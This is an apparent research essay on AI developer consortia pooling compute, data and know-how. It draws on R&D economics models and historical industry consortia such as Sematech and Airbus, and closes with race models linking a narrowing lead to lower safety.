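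The blueprint's cost forecast also now looks too low. It starts from $480 million for a leading training run in 2025 and assumes that the cost grows 2.4-fold a year, reaching $6.6 billion in 2028. Epoch AI now finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, from the same starting point, one run would cost about $21 billion in 2028, roughly as much as all the European commitments that Abecassis and colleagues count.

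Abecassis and colleagues consider matching American spending neither feasible nor necessary in the short term. They want the partnership to bet on new methods and on reliability, and they point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Such a bet might pay off, but nobody can plan on a breakthrough, and the leaders are looking for new methods too. The compute figures support the more modest claim that governments could probably train a strong model about a year behind the leaders if they build the computing capacity they have planned and use it together. That could be enough to make them less dependent on foreign suppliers, which is the partnership's main purpose.

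### Data that stays with its owner

Data is in one way easier to pool than compute, because any number of firms can train on the same dataset, while a chip can do only one job at a time. If five firms split the bill for a $50 million dataset equally, each gets all of it for $10 million. Abecassis and colleagues note that most of the data for frontier models is already public, and that the expensive part is the labelling and annotation that developers pay experts to do. Splitting these costs is therefore probably the most useful form of data pooling. Prime Intellect's practice environments for the Nemotron Coalition are an example.

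The simplest arrangement for existing data is a licence. The owner lets partners train on the data under certain conditions, in return for a fee or access to the resulting model. Even this takes a lot of paperwork. The AI Alliance asks anyone who offers data to Project Tapestry to describe its origin, its legal restrictions, any personal information in it, and whether partners may use it for base training, for post-training or only for tests. A licence also requires trust, because a partner with a copy of the data can misuse it, and removing data from a trained model is difficult without retraining the model.

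Some owners can't hand over their data, but federated training lets them take part by sending the model to the data. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a system built by three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, in which restricted data never leaves its original site. The laboratories tested it by further training Meta's Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on recent scientific papers split evenly among the sites. The system worked on both Nvidia and AMD chips, so partners need not buy the same hardware. Because the papers were public, the test showed that the system runs but did not measure how much restricted data would improve a model.

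Merging less often may harm training more when the partners' data differ. In Project Tapestry's first trials, the sites merged their weights half as often while keeping total training the same, and the result was about a third worse. Charles and colleagues found a much milder effect, but their sites all trained on parts of one dataset. Sites with text in different languages or from different fields probably push the model's weights in different directions, so they have to merge more often. If so, federated training is least efficient for the partners who have the most to offer each other.

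FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, avoids merging during training. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses which of several specialised parts, or experts, to use for each token. Each data owner receives the same public model and trains one new expert on its own data. The public part stays frozen, so all the experts learn to work with it and can later work together, even though their owners never coordinated. The owners contribute the finished experts rather than their data, and they can later withdraw an expert to remove its data's influence without retraining the rest.

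In the institute's tests on 31 tasks, adding the independently trained experts improved on the public model by 41% on average. Training the experts separately also solves much of a consortium's trust problem, because a member that leaves can take its contribution with it. However, FlexOlmo had only 37 billion parameters, and a consortium that wanted to build a frontier model this way would need a frontier-level public model as its base.

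### Shared base models and distillation

Members of the Nemotron Coalition are trying to build that base together. If a base model costs $100 million and each firm spends another $20 million adapting it, five firms working alone pay $600 million in total. With a shared base, they pay $200 million, or $40 million each instead of $120 million. Keeping the savings would lower their costs without making them more capable, but spending the savings on a better base would narrow the gap with the leaders.

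Members may worry that a partner will take the joint model and leave. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way to train and run a model together without ever assembling the full weights in one place, so a firm that left would not have a copy. The drawbacks are that members depend on each other for as long as they use the model and that they cannot release it openly.

Firms can also transfer abilities between models by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Imitating good answers takes much less compute than learning to find them. Within a consortium, the member with the best coding model could use it to teach the joint model to write code, and another member could do the same for mathematics. The joint model might then be better overall than any of its teachers. In each field, though, it would be hard to get far beyond the best teacher,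 and no member of a catch-up consortium has a frontier model to teach with. The leaders' terms of use forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs, and a firm willing to break those terms could do so without a consortium.

### Why know-how is the hardest to pool

SpaceXAI owns the largest known AI data centre, and Meta is building one more than twice as large, but neither firm is a leader. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta had struggled partly because it lacked a critical mass of top researchers, even though it had plenty of compute and data. More chips from partners would not solve the main problem for firms like these.

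Know-how can matter as much as hardware. It includes the mix of training data, the order of the training stages, the settings that keep a large run stable and the many ideas that failed. The EUROPA consortium's first attempts on JUPITER processed about 90 tokens per second per chip, and its engineers raised this to about 1,300 on the same machine. Much of that fourteenfold improvement only brought the speed up to what an experienced team would expect, but a less experienced team could have spent months on a run that was bound to fail.

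Know-how is difficult to trade because a buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it, and doesn't need to pay after seeing it. Patents solve this problem in some industries, but Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets. Partners can easily notice a missing chip, but they can't check whether a firm has shared all its know-how, because it can describe a method truthfully and leave out the one detail that makes it work.

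Much of the knowledge is also in people's heads, so the surest way to get it is to hire those people. Nvidia hired people from Poolside even though it already had a coalition of AI developers to learn from.

Some teams share their know-how with everyone. Marin, an open research project, began training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026 and, while the run is under way, is publishing its design, its data and its predictions of how well the model will learn (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). The team had earlier trained a smaller model with a method that was 3.6 times faster in practice than its previous one, and the model's loss came within 1% of the team's prediction.

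A trailing firm can learn a lot from Marin's work without joining anything. But Marin's planned run, with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, will take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, a two-hundredth of what Grok 4's training took, so Marin can't test which of its methods still work at the frontier.

### Do members contribute what they could?

The arithmetic so far assumes that members contribute their full share. Most economic research on whether they would builds on a model from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In the model, two firms, i and j, sell the same product at a price p = a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Firm i's cost per unit is c − xᵢ − βxⱼ, where xᵢ is the saving from its own research and β is the spillover, the share of the other firm's saving that it gets for free. Research costs γxᵢ²/2,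 so each further saving is more expensive than the last. The firms choose their research first and then their output.

Once research is settled, each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given the other's output. Its profit is then

πᵢ = [(a − c) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ]² / 9b − γxᵢ²/2.

If the firms choose research separately, each increases xᵢ until a little more would no longer raise its own profit. Setting the derivative to zero, with both firms alike, gives

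x (separate) = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, the result is

x (joint) = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

Firms do more research when they cooperate if the spillover β is above one half, because 1 + β is then greater than 2 − β. For example, with a − c = 10, b = 1 and γ = 4, cooperation lowers each firm's research from 1.14 to 0.72 when β is 0.2, and raises it from 0.76 to 1.22 when β is 0.8.

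When little of a firm's research leaks to its rival, part of the reward for research is taking the rival's customers. Partners who care about their combined profit don't gain from this, so they do less research. When a lot leaks, a firm working alone holds back because its rival gets most of the benefit for free. Deciding jointly removes this reason to hold back. Nobody has measured the leakage rate, β, for frontier AI. Trade secrets lower it, while published papers, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs raise it.

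A consortium can also change β by sharing results. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) separates the decision to share results from the decision to agree on how much research each firm will do. In its model, research effort spills over rather than savings, but the formulas above give a similar pattern if full sharing means β = 1.

| Arrangement | Research by each firm | Cost saving for each firm |
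|---|---|---|
| Separate research, spillover of 0.2 | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| Firms agree on research, spillover of 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Firms share all results but choose research separately | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Firms share all results and agree on research | 1.43 | 2.86 |

Sharing everything works very well if the firms also commit to doing a set amount of research. Without a commitment, each firm relies on the other's work, and both end up with smaller savings than if they had never cooperated. Kamien, Muller and Zang reached the same conclusion about both cases. Free-riding gets worse in larger groups. With five firms and the same numbers, full sharing saves each firm 5.3 per unit if they agree on research and only 0.75 if they do not, though the second figure is low partly because more competitors now divide the market.

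The Nemotron Coalition's loose terms make it look more like the arrangement without a commitment. But lower spending doesn't always mean free-riding. Firms that stop duplicating each other's work can get the same results for less, which may be one reason members of Sematech, an American chip consortium, cut their research budgets.

A consortium can reduce free-riding if it can measure contributions. The Covenant-72B run was open to anyone and paid participants, so it had to detect cheating. A checking program applied a sample of participants' updates to the model and measured whether the model got better at predicting text. It also compared the improvement on each participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. An update copied from another participant would show no extra improvement on the assigned text, and whoever submitted it could get a negative score. On average, 24.4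 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. Some of the remaining updates were faulty or suspicious, but the run also accepted at most 20 per round.

This works for compute because every contribution has a measurable effect on the model. Data owners could run a similar test by training with and without a dataset, at some expense. No such test exists for know-how, which trailing firms need most, so members can withhold it more easily than compute or data.

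### When the leader stands outside

In D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the two firms are alike and both belong to the venture, but a catch-up consortium leaves out the strongest competitor. Economists who study ventures that exclude rivals have mostly asked how many firms the members would choose to include. In *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly with Spillovers* (1995), Poyago-Theotoky found that members admit fewer firms than would be best for society, because each newcomer would become a stronger competitor. In *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (1995), Bloch found that firms that start out equal split into two groups, the larger with about three quarters of them. In both models, the outsiders fall behind the members, whereas the firm outside a catch-up consortium is already ahead.

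Suppose the earlier example also includes a leader that does no further research and whose unit cost is lower than the trailing firms' starting cost by d. The two trailing firms then do more research together than separately whenever β is above one third, rather than one half as before. They have less reason to hold back as partners because some of the customers they win now come from the leader instead of each other. By this reasoning, a common competitor makes a research pact more productive.

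A consortium is most likely to invest heavily when its members are already fairly close to the leader. If the two firms share everything and agree on research, each chooses x = (10 − d)/4, where d is the size of the lead. This gives 2.0 when the lead is 2 and 0.5 when it is 8. Firms that are far behind sell little, so they gain little from improving, even with a partner.

Consortium members also do less research if the leader can use their results. In the example with d = 4, each member does 1.5 units of research if the results stay inside the group, but only 0.43 if the leader gets them all for free, as it could after a fully open release. An open consortium therefore needs a sponsor that profits in some other way, as Nvidia does.

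Real leaders also keep doing research, and may do more when a challenger appears. The model includes no reward for finishing first and treats progress as a steady fall in costs, whereas a few months' difference in release date may win or lose an AI firm a large part of the market.

Many members of today's coalitions are not close rivals. A toolmaker like LangChain loses little if Mistral gets a better model, and may even gain from it. Such firms have less reason to hold back than the theoretical model suggests, but they also have less of the compute and know-how needed to train a frontier model. Firms like Mistral and Reflection AI have more of both to share, but sharing is riskier for them because they compete more directly.

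## What happened when lagging firms pooled research in other industries?

Trailing firms in the chip, computer and aircraft industries pooled their research long before AI firms did. Their record offers some evidence on whether members contribute enough to catch up and how leaders respond. The table compares five of the best-known attempts.

| Consortium | Who trailed whom | What the members pooled | Did the gap close? | How the leader's side reacted |
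|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project, 1976–80 | Five Japanese electronics companies behind IBM | Researchers and money for basic research on chip-making | Yes, in memory chips | Trade complaints, then an American consortium |
| Sematech, from 1987 | 14 American chip makers behind Japanese ones | Research on production methods, later grants to equipment makers | Yes, with help from trade policy and a cheaper dollar | New Japanese consortia |
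| US Memories, 1989–90 | American computer and chip companies behind Japanese memory makers | Money for joint factories | No, it closed before production | No clear response |
| Airbus, from 1970 | European aircraft makers behind Boeing | Development and production of whole aircraft | Yes, after about 30 years | Price cuts, new models and trade complaints |
| Apple–IBM–Motorola alliance, from 1991 | Three large companies behind Intel and Microsoft | Processor design and system software | For a while, in processors only | Faster Intel processors |

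### Japan's VLSI project

In autumn 1973, news reached Japan that IBM, by far the largest computer company of the time, was developing a new generation of machines called Future System. These would need chips with far more components than existing ones, a technology soon called very-large-scale integration (VLSI). The telephone company NTT responded first. By February 1975 it had signed a development agreement with Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi and planned to invest 20 billion yen over three years, as Shimura recounts in *IBM's Future System and NTT's Response* (2016).

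A larger project with government support began in March 1976. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Kiyonori Sakakibara, 1983) reconstructs its history from internal records and interviews with participants. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years, including 30 billion yen of interest-free loans from the state. The annual budget was two or three times what the five companies could otherwise have spent on chip research.

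The ruling party proposed the joint laboratory, and the companies, which had not wanted one, agreed in order to get the subsidies. They argued for half a year over where to put it and for about a year over what it should study. They settled on giving it only basic problems that all of them faced, such as how to draw finer lines on silicon and why silicon wafers warp. Two groups of companies did the applied work in separate laboratories, which exchanged little information. Yasuo Tarui, who ran the joint laboratory, later named this focus on common problems as one reason for its success, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*.

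About 100 researchers, most of them on loan from the five companies, worked together in the joint laboratory. The project as a whole produced more than 1,000 patent applications and three kinds of electron-beam machine for drawing lines a micrometre wide or less. Only 16% of the applications were for joint inventions by researchers from different companies, so even in this unusually close partnership, most inventors worked alone or with colleagues from their own firm.

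Tarui said the project had brought Japanese chip technology level with IBM's. In the 1980s the five companies took the lead in memory chips that stored 64 kilobits or more, according to the Computer History Museum's *1978*. It is harder to tell how much the project contributed to this, because three of the companies were also working with NTT and all five had their own research programmes.

IBM had abandoned Future System in 1975, before the joint laboratory opened. The Japanese companies spent four years trying to match a machine that IBM never released, which suggests that a rumour about a leader's plans can start a race as effectively as a real product.

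American chip makers complained that the project was a hidden trade barrier and unfairly denied them its patents. In January 1980 the Japanese trade ministry, MITI, announced that American companies could license the patents. A few years later American companies copied the idea.

### Sematech and the American response

By the mid-1980s, American chip makers were losing ground. Congress partly exempted research consortia from antitrust law in 1984, and three years later 14 chip makers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded Sematech to improve their production methods. Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* traces the consortium's design partly to the VLSI project. It adds that a Defense Science Board report, which treated the industry's decline as a possible threat to national security, helped persuade the government to pay half of Sematech's $200 million annual budget.

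The other half came from the members. Each paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and members lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff. At first Sematech bought and tested production machines at its own site in Austin, Texas, and passed the results on to its members. It also gave them a head start, because equipment makers that developed a machine with its help had to wait a year before selling it to non-members.

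Neither policy lasted. Sematech spent under $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989 and about $130 million, more than half its budget, in 1991. It also dropped the one-year wait in 1991, after outsiders and equipment makers criticised it. Improving the machines probably suited members who did not want to show each other how they ran their factories. But it also helped competitors, because the equipment makers could sell to foreign firms as well. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech had given up its original purpose of developing new production processes.

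Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested whether Sematech led its members to do more or less research. They compared members' and non-members' research spending as a share of sales, using the accounts of 71 American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 founding members. They controlled for lasting differences between firms, industry-wide changes from year to year, each firm's age and its spending in the previous year. Membership lowered the share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the method and the years included.

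In 1991 the members in the sample spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6% of sales. Irwin and Klenow estimate that without Sematech these firms would have spent about 12%, which is $300 million more. The estimated reduction is relative to other firms, whose average share of sales spent on research rose from 7.4% before 1988 to 11.3% afterwards. Members' average share also rose, but only from 10.5% to 11.4%.

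These figures allow a rough estimate of how much duplication Sematech removed. The $300 million is net of what members paid into the consortium, so they must have cut their own research by a little more than that, perhaps by up to $400 million. If Sematech's $200 million of work had exactly replaced work that each of the six firms was already doing, they could have cut $1.2 billion in total. By this estimate, they cut between a quarter and a third of that amount. Much of the joint research was apparently either new or a poor substitute for what the firms did themselves.

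Irwin and Klenow conclude that members shared results and so got the same knowledge for less money. Flamm and Wang consider the measured effect small and doubt that it can reveal the members' motives. They point out that a joint commitment to research can also lower spending when spillovers are small, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. Sharing can also increase spending. Suppose two firms each need $30 million of groundwork before they can start a $20 million project that would earn $45 million. Alone, each would spend $50 million and lose money, so neither starts. If they split the groundwork, each spends $35 million and makes a profit. Total research spending rises from zero to $70 million, even though the firms avoid duplicating work.

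American chip makers recovered their share of the world market. But Irwin and Klenow warn against giving Sematech the credit, because at about the same time the dollar fell, a trade agreement with Japan reduced foreign competition, and demand shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Their estimates of Sematech's effect on productivity were too imprecise to settle the matter. Perhaps the best evidence that Sematech was useful is that its members kept paying, and paid more than before, after the government subsidy ended in 1996.

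In the mid-1990s, Japanese companies modelled new consortia of their own on Sematech, so each country's catch-up effort had now prompted another one abroad. Sematech, which began as a way to compete with foreign rivals, also came to include some of them, though only after the Americans had caught up. It had turned away a Japanese company's American subsidiary in 1988, but in 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers, and in 1999 it reorganised as International Sematech, with foreign members.

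### US Memories

Some of the same companies also tried to share factories, which went much worse. In June 1989 seven of them, including IBM, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, announced US Memories, a joint company to make the latest memory chips with technology licensed from IBM. According to Physics Today's *Transpacific and Transatlantic Alliances Emerge in Chip Industry*, the plan was to raise $500 million from members, borrow another $500 million and build four plants, with the first chips due in 1991. Members also had to buy an agreed share of their memory chips from the joint company.

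The idea for US Memories dated from 1988, when memory chips were scarce and expensive. By the time the venture was announced, the price of a one-megabit chip had fallen from $40 to $14 within a year. Computer makers had little reason to tie themselves to a supplier that might be neither the best nor the cheapest, and Apple and Sun Microsystems refused to join. Tech Monitor reported that US Memories lowered its target to $300 million and still could not raise the money. Its president abandoned the effort on January 15, 1990.

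Nine days later, two of the seven backers had announced other partners. Intel would sell memory chips made by NMB Semiconductor of Japan, and IBM would develop a new generation of memory chips with Siemens of Germany. Both said they would have made these agreements anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Make Memory Chips in U.S. Fails* reports that an earlier American plan for a memory-chip partnership had also failed for lack of money.

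The Japanese leaders did not need to retaliate, because falling prices had already removed the members' reason for pooling. Similarly, AI companies that join a consortium because they fear losing access to good open models may stop contributing to a joint model if someone else publishes a good open one first.

### The Apple–IBM–Motorola alliance

Apple, IBM and Motorola were large companies when they formed an alliance in 1991, but Intel's processors and Microsoft's operating systems dominated personal computers. IBM contributed a fast processor design, Motorola contributed experience in mass-producing processors, and Apple contributed its software and a guaranteed market for the new chips. Apple and IBM also set up two joint companies, Taligent to write an operating system and Kaleida Labs to write multimedia software.

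Apple began selling Macintosh computers with the new PowerPC processor in 1994, and for some years the chip competed well with Intel's. The software side failed, and by the end of 1995 IBM was taking over Taligent and the partners had decided to close Kaleida. A processor has a fairly clear specification, but an operating system involves thousands of choices on which Apple and IBM had different interests, since they still sold competing computers.

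Intel kept releasing faster processors, including the Pentium Pro in 1995. It had other competitors too, so it is unclear how much of this speed was a response to the alliance. Intel sold far more processors than the alliance did and could spread the cost of each new design over many more sales. The alliance moved its members forward once but then could not keep up with Intel's spending, much as a pool of AI compute gives its members a one-time gain. In 2005 Apple announced that it would switch to Intel processors.

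### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus is the most successful of the five and pooled the most. French and German manufacturers founded it in 1970, and Spanish and British ones joined later. Each partner built particular parts of the aircraft, and they sold the finished planes together. This made them a single competitor in the market for large airliners, whereas the members of Sematech went on selling rival chips.

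European governments gave Airbus substantial financial help. Its first aircraft, the A300, entered the market in 1974. By 1998 Airbus had sold 481 of them, while Boeing had sold about 1,185 of its 747s. Airbus did not overtake Boeing in annual deliveries until 2003, 29 years after the A300 entered the market, according to Wikipedia's *Competition between Airbus and Boeing*.

Irwin and Pavcnik (2001), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, studied how competition changed over much of this time, using worldwide prices and sales of wide-body aircraft from 1969 to 1998. They estimated that a 1% price increase reduced a model's market share by about 2.9% in the early 1970s and 7.8% in the late 1990s, as airlines became readier to switch to another model. They used these figures to calculate the manufacturers' markup, the part of the price left after the cost of building one more plane. In their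 simplest model, it fell from 36% of the price to 15%.

The airliner manufacturers competed harder even though there were fewer of them. Lockheed had stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997. This suggests that a race does not necessarily become less intense when there are fewer racers. Irwin and Pavcnik attribute the increased competition partly to the growing number of models each company offered and the growing stock of used aircraft.

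The simplest model leaves out that planes get cheaper to build with practice. A manufacturer may sell the first ones at a loss to gain that experience. When Irwin and Pavcnik assumed that costs fall by 20% each time total output doubles, they found that markups were lowest in the periods after new models arrived, in the mid-1970s, mid-1980s and mid-1990s. Boeing's 767 came out at about the same time as the Airbus A310, and its 777 came out two years after the A330 and A340. These dates are consistent with Boeing responding to Airbus, though they don't prove that it would have been slower without the competition.

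Boeing also sought help from its government. After Air India cancelled an order for Boeing 757s because Airbus had offered steep discounts on the A320, the United States threatened trade measures. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to ban production subsidies and limit direct government support to 33% of the cost of developing a new aircraft.

In the later version of their study, Irwin and Pavcnik estimate that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after the 1992 agreement, which is what they would expect if building a plane had become about 5% more expensive. The estimate was as high as 9.4% when they allowed for fewer other influences. Airbus's prices did not rise significantly more than Boeing's. The limit on subsidies may therefore have weakened price competition between the two firms, but the evidence only compares prices before and after the agreement.

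### Evidence from Japan's other consortia

Japan's government sponsored many research consortia, which gives a larger sample for judging what a typical consortium achieves than individual cases do. In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), Branstetter and Sakakibara found that companies that frequently took part spent more on research and got more out of it. In *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, Mariko Sakakibara reports that one additional project a year raised a company's patents per dollar of research by 4% to 8%.

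A second study, Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, used data on about 145 projects that started between 1980 and 1992. It counted each company's patents in the fields a consortium targeted, before, during and after the project, and compared members with similar companies outside the consortium. In the strictest version of the analysis, which controls for lasting differences between companies and projects, membership raised the number of American patents by about 5%. Japanese companies usually sought American patents only for their more promising ideas, so this measure gives less weight to trivial inventions. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports that a later study found a 13% gain in research productivity for robot technology.

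A consortium did better if its members worked on similar technology. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured the similarity between two companies as

T = (Fᵢ · Fⱼ) / √[(Fᵢ · Fᵢ)(Fⱼ · Fⱼ)],

where F lists how many patents a company has in each field. If one company has 30 patents in lithography and 40 in chip design, and another has 40 and 30, T is 2,400 / 2,500, or 0.96. If they have no fields in common, it is zero. The average across consortia was 0.47.

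By one of their estimates, members of a consortium whose average similarity was one standard deviation (0.21) higher each produced about 14% more American patents. When members competed in more of the same product markets, again by one standard deviation, they produced about 8% fewer. The first result held up in the strictest test, but the second was no longer statistically significant. Both findings fit the theory that firms gain most from pooling research when they can use each other's results but don't compete for the same customers.

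Consortia also did better when they concentrated on basic research, although Branstetter and Sakakibara had the survey answers to test this for only 53 of the projects in their sample. Having a central laboratory, as the famous VLSI project did, made no clear difference. The size of the budget did not matter much either. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest this is because a consortium's design matters more than its money, but they acknowledge that the reason may be that they could not measure each company's spending very accurately.

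They also found signs that members held back discoveries. Before 1990, patents from a government-sponsored project usually belonged to the consortium rather than to the company whose staff had made the invention. In a less strict comparison, members' lead over other companies in patenting shrank from about 74% in the fifth year after the start to 14% in the eighth, then jumped to 86% in the ninth, by which time most projects had ended. These percentages are probably far too high, given the 5% in the strictest test, but their timing suggests that companies kept useful discoveries back until they could patent them in their own names. Some of the increase may instead come from further work they did after the project.

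Companies told interviewers that they often ran their own parallel programme when a joint project looked commercially promising. Pooling therefore reduced duplication least for the most valuable technologies. Mistral similarly trained its own large model while working on Nvidia's.

Using 13 years of data on 267 Japanese companies, Mariko Sakakibara found that companies spent more on research when their consortium partners came from other industries or had different technical knowledge, because they had more to learn from each other and less reason to fear each other as competitors. In consortia of similar companies, sharing costs was a more important motive. If AI firms behave in the same way, a varied group like the Nemotron Coalition is more likely than a group of close rivals to increase its members' research effort.

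### How well does the comparison with AI hold up?

Mariko Sakakibara counted 237 government-sponsored consortia in Japan from 1959 to 1992 and found no clear link between consortia and an industry's competitiveness. People remember one of them, the VLSI project, because the Japanese chip industry went on to lead the world, but few of the others are known outside Japan. In the 398 responses to her survey, research managers valued better-trained researchers and greater awareness of research more than any product, and did not consider consortia critical to their competitive position. Japan's joint software projects, which are closer to AI than chip factories are, mostly failed.

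Even the 5% gain may be somewhat too high for a typical firm, because governments tend to invite companies that are already good at research, and the statistical studies can't fully correct for this. A 5% productivity gain would do little to help the members of an AI consortium catch up, because the leaders would make an equal gain within weeks if their effective progress continued at anything like its present pace.

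The three consortia that caught up all had public money, while US Memories and the Apple–IBM–Motorola alliance relied on private funds. Five cases are too few to prove that subsidies caused the success, and governments also helped in other ways, such as the trade agreement that protected American chip makers. But a subsidy solves one problem of private consortia by giving companies a reason to stay when their partners contribute little or the market worsens. Nvidia gives members of the Nemotron Coalition a similar reason by supplying the compute, at least for as long as the project helps it sell chips.

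AI also moves faster than these industries did. The members of the VLSI project took about a year to agree on research topics, and they had time for this because the project lasted four years. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a one-year delay would cancel the gain that five equal firms get from pooling their budgets. An AI consortium can avoid such arguments by letting one company decide, as the Nemotron Coalition does, or by sticking to a simple project such as a shared dataset.

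The biggest difference is who could be harmed. A faulty memory chip harms its maker and the customers who bought it, while an advanced AI system might in the worst case harm everyone, including careful competitors. The chip consortia never had to decide whether a product was too dangerous to release, so we can't infer from them whether AI firms in a similar arrangement would agree to wait. A shared danger might give AI firms a reason to cooperate on safety that chip makers lacked, but it would also make any loss of care in a faster race much more harmful.

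Aviation is a closer comparison, because accidents kill people and a regulator must approve each type of aircraft. In 2011 Boeing was considering an entirely new short-range plane, but it decided to update the old 737 instead when a large American customer prepared to order the more fuel-efficient version of the A320 that Airbus had just launched. Two of the updated planes, called the 737 MAX, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the new Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule at the expense of safety. Airbus, once a consortium, was by then a single company and Boeing's equal, so the danger came from close competition long after the consortium had caught up.

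## Does a stronger challenger make the race faster and less safe?

Close competition hurried Boeing, and firms in economists' models of races also try hardest when competition is close. In the early models, from the 1980s, firms compete for a patent and can see each other's progress. More recent models add the risk that a firm in a hurry causes a disaster. They don't all lead to the same conclusion about whether a stronger challenger is dangerous, mainly because their assumptions differ about what firms know and what they win.

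### Effort peaks when rivals are level

A firm that is behind may give up, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) and Harris and Vickers showed in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985). Suppose firm A needs two more breakthroughs to win a patent and firm B needs four. B can win only by working much faster than A, but A can see this and speed up too. B is bound to lose, so it stops spending money on the race. A can then finish at the pace it would choose without a rival.

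B has more reason to continue if luck might put it ahead. Harris and Vickers added luck in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that effort increases as the gap closes. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues made a similar argument about competition in general. More competition leads firms with equally good technology to innovate more, because each wants to escape the other, but discourages firms that are far behind.

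A consortium that cuts the number of breakthroughs B still needs from four to two would therefore bring B back into the race and make A hurry. If it only cuts the number from eight to six, B still gives up and A doesn't need to react.

But a faster race is not necessarily less safe. In these early models, the research itself harms nobody. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) name this as the main difference from their own model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in which research can lead to a disaster that hits both firms.

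### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race that includes safety. Each firm has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety slows a firm down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Firms value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a firm minds losing. If e is 0, the firm doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

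Suppose all the firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest challenger by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the challenger can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller, without tempting the challenger to overtake.

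With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20%. If a consortium cuts the lead to 0.2, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk triples to 60%, even if the consortium doesn't win or release anything dangerous itself.

The effect reverses if the consortium overtakes the leader by a wide margin, because it can then use some of its lead to work on safety.

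| Capability the consortium gains | Who is ahead | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Old leader, by 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | Old leader, by 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | Nobody | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | Consortium, by 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | Consortium, by 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |

The risk returns to its starting level only if the consortium gains twice the original gap. Pooling is unlikely to achieve this because it gives members a one-time gain of about a year while the leaders keep advancing. A consortium that does somewhat better than expected is more likely to end up in the middle of the table, where the risk is higher.

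### Does pooling make rivals friendlier?

Halving enmity (e) to 0.25 would also bring the leader's safety back to 0.8 when its lead is 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that firms could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging into joint projects, which sounds like an argument for consortia.

However, the relevant e is how much the challenger minds losing to the leader. Consortium members may come to mind less if a partner wins, but that doesn't change how much they mind losing to a firm outside the consortium. If they share profits only with each other, they still get nothing when the leader wins.

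Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, worked out what happens if all the firms promise to give away a share τ of the winner's profits. If firms dislike the recipients as much as they dislike a winning rival, the effective enmity becomes

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τe).

With e = 0.5, the winner would have to give away two thirds of its profits to halve the enmity. Bova and colleagues propose that a promise to share profits should bind a firm only once all its competitors have signed. Under that rule, a consortium of trailing firms couldn't make the promise binding unless the leader also signed.

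The consortium's sponsor, Nvidia, may matter more than its members. Nvidia sells chips to the leaders as well as to its partners, so it probably minds a victory by Anthropic or OpenAI less than Mistral does. If Nvidia decides how carefully to test the joint model, the consortium may have a lower e than its members would have on their own.

### When fewer racers make a difference

Pooling can also turn several racers into one. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, whether this helps depends on what firms know.

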